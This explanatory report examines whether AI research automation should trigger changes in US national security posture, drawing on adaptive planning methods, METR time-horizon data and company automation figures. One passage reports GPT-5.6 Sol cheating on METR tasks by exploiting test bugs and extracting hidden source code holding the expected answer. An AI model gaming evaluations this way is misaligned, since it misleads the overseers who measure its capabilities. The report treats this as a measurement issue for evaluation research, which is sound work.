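# Automation of AI research as a trigger for changing national security posture

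## What would it mean to make AI research automation a national security trigger?

Automating AI research means having AI systems do work that human researchers and engineers used to do, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that build the most capable systems already use their own models this way. Some researchers expect the practice to speed up AI progress so much that governments would have little time to react. A state could therefore decide in advance that certain evidence of a speed-up will change its security posture, meaning the authorities, resources, plans and declared policy it maintains toward a threat or rival. That evidence would be the trigger, much as a river reaching a set level triggers an evacuation. The question matters most for the United States and its main competitor in frontier AI, China.

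### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Development starts when a researcher suspects that a different mix of data or a change to the training method would make the next model better. An engineer writes the code, and the team tests the idea in experiments that use a fraction of the computing power needed for the full model. Changes that work go into a training run, in which a large cluster of chips spends weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Staff then evaluate the model's abilities and check it for faults and dangers, and they use what they learn to come up with new ideas.

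*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The report divides AI research between two jobs. Research engineers implement experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design the experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing power. The report groups the tasks into four levels of roughly increasing difficulty for a machine: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership.

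AI has taken on the lower-level tasks of AI research first. At the time of the workshop, it helped most with coding, though developers also used language models to filter training data and to grade other models' answers, which had once required human judgement. One company employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward), far more than he could have made himself. Higher-level work, such as ideation and strategy, is harder to automate and to observe. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark (standard test) for either, and they warn that little evidence of progress in these areas may appear until shortly before full automation.

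### Why this capability stands apart

Once AI systems do enough AI research, the systems it produces also carry out the next round of research. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which build better ones in turn. In the strict sense, this happens without human involvement. Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up far beyond its earlier rate. Writers call it fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts years. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI improving AI, in which each round of improvement comes sooner than the last. The phrase goes back to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who wrote in 1964 that after the first smarter-than-human machine "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

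A company can automate much of its research without any of this happening. A step that AI cannot do, or a shortage of computing power, might hold up everything else. Some observers consider the current tools no more unusual a change than the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

Security agencies have long lists of AI capabilities to worry about, such as help with making a pathogen or breaking into a network. Each has its own defences and expected date of arrival. Automating AI research would bring all of those dates forward. If two years of progress at the old rate took only six months, the cyber and biological capabilities that analysts expected in two years would arrive in six months. Capabilities that nobody had thought to list would also arrive sooner, while patching a power grid or passing a law would take as long as before.

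Toner and colleagues describe two dangers, speed and loss of understanding. As AI systems do more of the research, they produce fewer results that people can follow, and people have less time to review them. Competition would push companies to automate research even if their own staff disliked it. Faster research could also widen the gap between the best system inside a company and the best one for sale. The workshop's participants disagreed about how likely an explosion in AI capabilities was. They broadly agreed that one was possible, that it could happen in secret with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company, and that governments should prepare now.

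A serious objection to treating research automation as the master capability is that skill at AI research may not carry over to other fields. Some participants thought it self-evident that a system able to do such research would also be capable at much else. Others expected each new field to require its own costly data and slow trial and error in the physical world. If the second group is right, large effects outside the AI companies would lag behind automation inside them, which would give governments time to respond. The objection is stronger for medicine or manufacturing than for cyber operations, which require many of the same skills as research engineering. Governments would still have reason to watch the companies closely, because they can use the lag only if they know it has begun.

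The workshop's most awkward finding for planners is that both sides can explain away evidence against their forecasts. People who expect rapid progress can blame a model's failure on poor software tools that will soon be fixed, while people who expect a plateau can attribute a success to a task that was unusually easy to specify and grade. New data may not settle the disagreement before AI research is automated, so a government that waits for the experts to agree may wait too long.

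### Signposts and triggers

Planners in other fields have worked on this problem for decades. Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) argued that when many futures are plausible, there may be no fixed policy that does well in all of them, so policies should adapt as new information comes in. The hard part is arranging the adaptation in advance, so that it does not depend on someone noticing the need for it at the time.

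Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) starts from a finished plan and asks which of its assumptions are "load-bearing", meaning that the plan fails without them, and which are vulnerable to events. For assumptions that are both, planners take shaping actions to try to keep the assumption true, take hedging actions to prepare for its failure, and identify signposts, which are warning signs that it has failed or is dangerously weak. The method developed in military planning. Dewar reports that in 1987 his team found an unstated assumption in a proposed American doctrine, that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The drafters revised the doctrine to address that assumption openly.

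A comparable assumption in current policy would be that AI progress will stay slow enough for legislation, procurement and diplomacy to keep up at their normal speed. Limiting how fast companies hand research over to AI would be a shaping action, while drafting emergency powers and training people to use them would be a hedge.

In Dewar's usage, a signpost can itself be a threshold. Adaptive policymaking, a later method that Walker helped develop, usefully separates the two. As *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) explains, a signpost is the information that planners track, and a trigger is the critical value of that information at which a response planned in advance begins. The response can defend the basic plan, correct it, exploit an opportunity, or start a full reassessment if the plan's main assumptions have clearly failed.

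Haasnoot and colleagues combine this with a second idea, the adaptation tipping point, meaning the conditions under which a policy no longer meets its objectives. They draw the possible policies in a diagram resembling a metro map, in which each line runs until its tipping point and the planner must change to another. The date of a tipping point varies with the scenario, but they think a rough estimate is enough, provided the planner changes policy before reaching it. In a 2018 paper, *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen use the term "decision node" for the latest moment at which a planner can start the next action in time. They find it by counting backwards from the tipping point.

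According to the same paper, a good signpost should be measurable, timely and reliable, convince the people who have to act, and connect to an institution with the power to do so. These criteria conflict. Signposts close to the source of change tend to give earlier notice, while those that record actual harm are more convincing. The same trade-off applies to AI. Tests of what a model can do come early but do not reflect real working conditions. Records of how companies use their models show real work, but they come later, and the companies may not wish to share them.

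### The Thames Barrier

London's flood defences are an example of the method. After the floods of 1953, Britain took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that closes against storm tides, and its associated defences (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008). *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, the paper that gives this figure, also describes how planners approached the next round, a programme named Thames Estuary 2100.

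The planners choose an indicator, for example the sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. They set the threshold at which the present defences will need an upgrade, and estimate how long the upgrade will take to plan and build. They use the measured rate of rise to project when the water will reach the threshold, then subtract the planning and building time to find the decision date. Because the projection is uncertain, they set that date earlier than the best estimate alone would require.

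The Environment Agency manages flood risk in England. In the current plan, its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives 2070 as the year when the existing barrier will probably stop providing the required protection. The barrier has to be replaced or improved by then, so the agency intends to choose among seven options by 2040. Until it chooses, it wants rights to the land each option would need.

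Ten years of monitoring found the sea rising at about the expected rate, and Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports no reason in those results to change the 2070 date. The agency nevertheless moved the decision date from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction, as its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains. The trigger moved because officials had changed their view of how long their response would take.

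Flood planners call that building time the "lead time". For AI, a clearer name is "response time", meaning the time needed to notice that a trigger has been reached, decide on a response, and carry it out. "Lead time" can then mean the time between the trigger and the development it warns of. A trigger is useful only if the lead time is at least as long as the response time.

The comparison with London's flood planning makes AI policy look easier than it is. Anyone can measure the water level in the Thames, but private companies hold much of the evidence on research automation. Sea level can be projected from a long record, while AI progress might change pace abruptly. The most important difference is that a rival state may well react to Washington's plans.

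### Three postures

A government on an emergency footing uses exceptional powers, staff and decision speed to handle AI development. The United States might use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president broad authority to regulate industry for national defence. Most of the direct effects of an emergency footing are domestic, although a rival could interpret it as the start of a sprint to develop AI.

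Cooperation means that rivals exchange warnings, adopt common safety rules or accept limits on development that each side can check. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, includes an early form of this in its 23 "low-regret" proposals. It recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare means of verification.

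Coercive action is pressure meant to stop or slow a rival's AI programme. It ranges from export controls, which the United States already applies to advanced chips, to sabotage and military attack. A false alarm means acting on a sign when no fast takeoff follows. If the action were sabotage or military attack, a false alarm could mean a war over a mistaken forecast, so it would be reckless to use a trigger suited only to drafting emergency plans.

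### Eight worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows most clearly how far the choice among these postures depends on the pace of AI progress. The *Foreign Affairs* essay is by Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in the US government. They ask whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability and capable of improving itself, or level off for a long period with uneven strengths. They also ask whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier or preparing to imitate. With two answers to each of the three questions, there are eight possible worlds.

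| Catching up | China | If AI accelerates to superintelligence | If AI levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Possible "Manhattan Project 2.0"; tightest export controls; perhaps mutual restraint | Long innovation race, with research spending below emergency level |
| Hard | Not racing | United States alone at the top and able to slow down for safety | Comfortable lead; time to spread safe systems among partners |
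| Easy | Racing | Defensive race; hardening against cyber and biological threats | Race to spread American systems abroad; export controls lose value |
| Easy | Not racing | Short period alone in front, to block others or build defences | Contest over deployment, like that over 5G |

The two worlds in the top row differ only in whether AI accelerates. In both, catching up is hard and China is racing. With acceleration, all three postures come into play: national mobilisation, a restraint agreement that Sullivan and Feldman consider fragile, and, if the United States gets there first, a decision about whether to stop others from following. Without it, the contest calls for industrial policy and patience.

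The right posture depends on more than acceleration. In the second row, superintelligence is within reach, but according to the essay a Manhattan-style mobilisation is probably unnecessary because no rival is close. Evidence of research automation bears mainly on the first question. A government that changed posture on that evidence alone would be guessing at the other two, and the change itself could alter the answers. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if China were not already racing, an American superintelligence would make it start almost overnight.

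They want a plan ready for each world, and they want the intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress, the speed of copying and shifts in Chinese investment, and to update the odds accordingly. They do not say what reading of any of these should put a plan into effect. A trigger would give officials a definite time to act, which gradually rising odds do not, and would make an unwelcome result harder to explain away. But a number fixed in advance can turn out to measure the wrong thing, so Haasnoot and colleagues allow signposts and their critical values to change as knowledge improves. That flexibility could also let officials revise a threshold to avoid a decision they dread.

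## What do task time horizons and sudden capability jumps show?

Planners tracking the automation of AI research need a measure they can compare from one model to the next. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. A government could set a trigger at a particular horizon, such as a month of human work. It could also watch for a sudden jump, meaning a model that does far better than the trend predicts. Both approaches depend on how METR measures time horizons.

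### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures time horizons with a suite of tasks (228 since January 2026), mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Every task comes with full instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR times professionals, who have about five years' experience on average and are paid to finish each task as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate.

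METR then gives the tasks to an AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it run commands and work through many steps. The agent tries each task several times. Reviewers look for cheating, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

Agents pass fewer of the longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the decline. In a March post on the statistics behind the measure, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

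p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. p follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve when t is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of t covers the same distance. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

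Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, which together imply a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model's success rate would fall from 80 percent on 70-minute tasks to 40 percent on 24-hour tasks. Because the decline is so gradual, the model can seem able to do more than a day's work or only an hour's, depending on the success rate required.

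A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. METR found that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

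### The series and its doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and just over three and a half hours for GPT-5.

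The doubling time for task time horizons depends heavily on the trend's start date. It is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. These correspond to roughly 4-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold growth per year. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's old task suite, compared with 131 on the new one. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A government watching for a shorter doubling time would therefore have found one in January 2026, even though no model had changed.

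A correction followed on 3 March. METR's fitting procedure had penalized high values of β, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older models less. The trend hardly changed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page based on METR's October 2026 data file, gives a corrected doubling time since 2023 of 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158. The 89-day figure predates the correction.

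The corrected values in Metavert's table for the most recent models are:

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon (95 percent interval) | 80 percent horizon (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
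| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Even the ranking of models by time horizon depends on the success rate used. Claude Opus 4.6 has a much longer time horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro at a 50 percent success rate, but a shorter one at 80 percent.

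Nobody knows whether the faster growth since 2024 will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of the computing budget. Companies could increase that share very quickly while it was small, but they cannot keep doing so. By late 2026, growth had not clearly slowed. On 20 November, METR published a new version of its chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

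### Extrapolating to a month of work

Forecasters often ask when the time horizon will reach 167 hours, roughly a working month. Starting from 16 hours, about the most that METR's older suite can measure, that requires a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. Counting from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in February 2027 if it doubles every 89 days (about 10 months in total), in late spring 2027 if it doubles every four months (13.5 months), and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months (24 months).

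The starting value is also uncertain, so the table below shows the same calculation for both ends of the Mythos Preview interval and for its 80 percent horizon.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| 8.5 hours (low end of interval) | 4.3 | 13 months | 17 months | 30 months |
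| 55 hours (high end of interval) | 1.6 | 5 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 3.1 hours (80 percent success) | 5.8 | 17 months | 23 months | 40 months |

The answers run from five months to more than three years, and every one of them assumes that growth stays exponential.

Forecasts from the long-run trend have so far tended to be too slow. METR (2026) noted in January that the original study had projected a month-long horizon for 2030. The same seven-month doubling time now points to 2028, because horizons have since grown faster than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar error. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but within weeks METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take that estimate literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much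 too conservative.

The shape of the growth curve is a more serious uncertainty than its slope. Some forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential, because a system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over weeks should be able to do so over months. The METR author saw merit in a version of this argument but warned that little data exists on how strong the effect would be. In one prominent forecasting model, changing this assumption alone moves the date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Experience with people gives some reason to doubt the argument, since a junior developer who handles two-week tasks well is not necessarily ready to direct a project lasting years.

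Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that it does, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth on METR's chart may reflect how little difficulty rose over this range.

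### What a long horizon leaves open about research

METR's tasks differ too much from a researcher's job to show that a system with a 167-hour horizon could be left to work alone for a month. The tasks are self-contained and include no back-and-forth with a manager, while most month-long projects involve other people. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so a system should be compared with a new hire or a freelancer rather than an employee who knows the project well. Results in one field also transfer poorly to others. When METR applied the method to tasks that require using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

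A doubled time horizon also does not double the amount of research that AI can take over. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. The METR author explains that working out the effect on research speed requires records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and coding by hand, which a time horizon does not include.

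Data from inside the companies show how large the gap between benchmark results and real work can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's curve, Mythos Preview, a model from April, would complete about 80 percent of three-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents complete 80 percent of real tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some gap is expected, because an expert may do one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but the gaps Naam reports are well over tenfold.

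Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the forecasts, so the gap is widening. That holds for his 80 percent figures, but OpenAI's own numbers show faster growth at lower success rates. In March, its agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35 percent of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. The comparison is rough, because staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved. Still, it suggests that agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones.

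METR tested judgement directly in its November update. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check the choice of a research direction. The time horizon is therefore a reasonable indicator for the engineering side of AI research, but a much weaker one for the ideation and strategy that Toner and colleagues placed at the top of their scale.

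### Where the scale runs out

In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The older suite, which produced every value in the series above, has only five tasks that take people 16 hours or more and none that take more than 30. On 8 May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In a March post, METR calculated that 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Allowing for this noise could lower the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent.

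Results on easy tasks can also distort estimates of long time horizons. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its success rate could only improve. Failures on very short tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Because there are too few long tasks to constrain the curve at that end, small changes elsewhere move the result by hours.

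METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but individual horizons changed far more. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. The trend could still be biased if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. Only METR has the data to check this.

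A trigger threshold such as 40 hours depends on the least reliable part of the measurement, while the reliable part, the slope, takes years to establish. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the uncertainty intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was plainly more capable. Noise that can hide 15 months of progress could also hide an abrupt change over one quarter.

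Cheating makes matters worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR obtained three values:

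| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The lowest and highest values are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR considered none of the values robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond others of its time, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement was sensible, but because it relies partly on the trend, it cannot show whether the trend has broken.

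In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar for systems whose main weakness is reliability, and he notes that the task suite has plenty of room left if one demands 80 percent. The objection is fair, and the 80 percent figure is the better one to watch for many security purposes. But both figures come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not separate measurements, and using other reasonable curves can as much as double the 80 percent horizons of recent models. The objection also matters less where a computer can check the work, because a company can run an agent many times and keep the attempt that succeeds.

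### Telling a jump from a trend

For use as a trigger, a jump should mean a departure from the earlier trend that is too large for measurement error to explain. People often use the word more loosely, for a new model that impressed them. A jump in level also differs from a change in rate. Suppose an index of capability has been rising 14 points a year. If one model adds seven extra points and growth then continues as before, each later level arrives six months earlier than forecast. If the rate instead doubles to 28 points a year, the gap grows by another six months every six months.

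A jump in level and a doubling of the rate can look identical early on. Half a year after the change, the index is 14 points higher in both cases. After two years, it is 35 points higher if there was only a jump and 56 points higher if the rate doubled. A government cannot tell which has happened from a single surprising model, so it needs results from the models that follow.

Past progress is a mild reason to expect trends to hold. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought larger training runs and more reinforcement learning might push horizons to eight hours by August 2025. Progress that year was perhaps 50 percent faster than its historical rate, but with no very large jumps.

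Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a sudden capability jump. Its 50 percent time horizon was 12 hours, up from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. A 129-day doubling time would have predicted about 7.4 hours. When METR recalculated the horizon without the tasks it had made public, it dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly on trend. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public tasks on optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and the scores seem legitimate. The model had probably improved a great deal at one kind of work, and the gain looked general because the task suite was small.

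Mythos Preview, in April 2026, is a harder case because it gives some evidence of a jump in reliability but not enough to establish one. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the model represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own capability index. Todd therefore predicted that METR would measure a time horizon of around 40 hours at 50 percent success and six hours at 80 percent, and he named the second figure as a key thing to watch. METR measured 17.4 and 3.1 hours for an early version. Two months of growth at the 129-day doubling rate would have taken Claude Opus 4.6's horizons to about 16.7 and 1.6 hours. Mythos Preview was therefore on trend at 50 percent and at nearly twice the trend at 80 percent, although 1.6 hours is still just inside the uncertainty interval for the 80 percent measurement.

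Todd considered four explanations for the result on Anthropic's index. It could be a fluke, or the product of an unusually large increase in training compute, which would raise the level once and could not continue at the same pace. Models might be learning general skills that make longer and longer tasks easier. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to speed up progress. He found the fluke and the large training run most plausible, partly because the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Only the other two explanations imply a lasting change in the rate of progress, and only the one about researcher productivity would be a sign that AI is accelerating its own development.

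The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a less dramatic picture. It combines 37 benchmarks into one score. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that frontier scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but it is partly to be expected because the rule was derived from models that METR had tested.

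Outside estimates placed Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch's index. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index showed a jump because it contained more coding and agent tasks. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data, and that one just converted it to Epoch's scale to include models from OpenAI and Google. If the reader is right, the disagreement is about which models to compare Mythos Preview with. It was a leap over Anthropic's earlier models but much closer to normal for the whole field, because Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. A government worried about the frontier should care more about the comparison with the whole field.

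The smoothness of a broad index can also hide a jump in a single ability. A model can become much better at breaking into computer networks while its average across 37 benchmarks barely moves. The index is the better guide to whether AI progress as a whole has changed speed, but officials need tests of specific dangerous abilities to notice when one emerges.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how much testing software can affect a benchmark score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, and people can solve all of its environments. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 percent, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that on 3 September the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 percent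 with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's working context. The same model got both scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference is not progress over time.

The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like result. Even that is a large rise in six months, but test designers tend to choose problems just beyond the reach of current systems, so scores can climb steeply once models begin to solve them. Scores also cannot exceed 100 percent, so they cannot measure how far ability has grown once models have solved most of the problems. If ARC-AGI-3 were used as a signpost, the trigger would have to specify the harness in advance.

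### Models outside the public record

Public charts plot models by release date, which can be months after training, so steady progress can look like sudden jumps. Suppose a company trains a model every three months, each 3.5 points better than the last, and releases only every third one. Outsiders see no change for nine months and then a rise of 10.5 points.

Metavert reports that METR studied AI companies' internal models between mid-February and mid-March 2026. METR judged that their time horizons were probably at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and three to four hours at 80 percent, while the best public values were about 12 hours and 1.5 hours. Those internal estimates are very close to what METR later measured for Mythos Preview. METR added the Mythos Preview values to its public chart on 8 May, more than seven weeks after the study period ended. A trigger tied to that chart would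 have been late by at least that long.

Withholding models from the public can also hide a change in the rate of progress. The AI newsletter thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. That interpretation no longer fits when the company's internal models are included. Those models come from METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. A faster rate should produce several successive models above the old trend line, so these models are much stronger evidence of a change than Mythos Preview was by itself.

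They still cover only one company's models on that company's index. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up, an effect that would fade as Anthropic reached the frontier. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only about 17 percent above Epoch's figure for the field, far from a doubling. The two companies' numbers use different benchmarks and baselines, so they do not contradict each other. A government would need scores for every leading company's unreleased models on the same tests to find out whether progress at the frontier as a whole has changed speed.

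## How much of AI research is AI doing, and how can outsiders tell?

To tell how much of a speed-up comes from AI doing the research, a government needs to know how people and models divide the work inside each leading company. Test scores would not show AI's share of the speed-up, even if they were comparable across all of those companies.

Companies publish several measures of AI's role in AI research, and some track progress much more closely than others. The share of code that AI writes is the easiest to count but tracks progress least closely. The share of research tasks that AI leads tracks it more closely, and uplift, meaning how much more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it, does so more closely still. The acceleration factor measures progress itself. It is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, so a factor of 2 means that one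 year now brings as much progress as two years did then.

### Code and tasks

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes more than 80 percent of the code that the company's engineers merge into its codebase, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic's leadership estimates more than 90 percent when scripts and experimental code are included, according to The Decoder. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. At Google, AI generates half of new code, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

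The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of faster research. That share is the same whether an engineer plans a program in detail and has Claude fill in the lines or gives Claude a goal and comes back in an hour. And once AI writes 95 percent of the code, the share has almost no room left to rise, even if people still make every important research decision.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. If output rose eightfold and AI wrote 80 percent of it, the code written by people would still be 1.6 times the earlier total. Yet The Decoder quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. AI probably helped write much of the code that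 the company credits to people.

Kwa (2026), in a post for METR, argues that an eightfold rise in code would still imply a large uplift. If each line is as good and as concise as before, he finds that the uplift from coding agents alone is above two in every standard economic model he considered. If every research project needed a fixed amount of code, eight times the code would mean eight times the projects. The real gain is smaller because people use more code per project when it is easier to produce. In one textbook model, output grows by 8^s, where s is the weight of coding in research. Output rises 2.8 times with a weight of one half, 2 times with one third, and 1.7 times with one quarter. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The assumption about code quality is the most doubtful part, since Anthropic warns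 about this problem.

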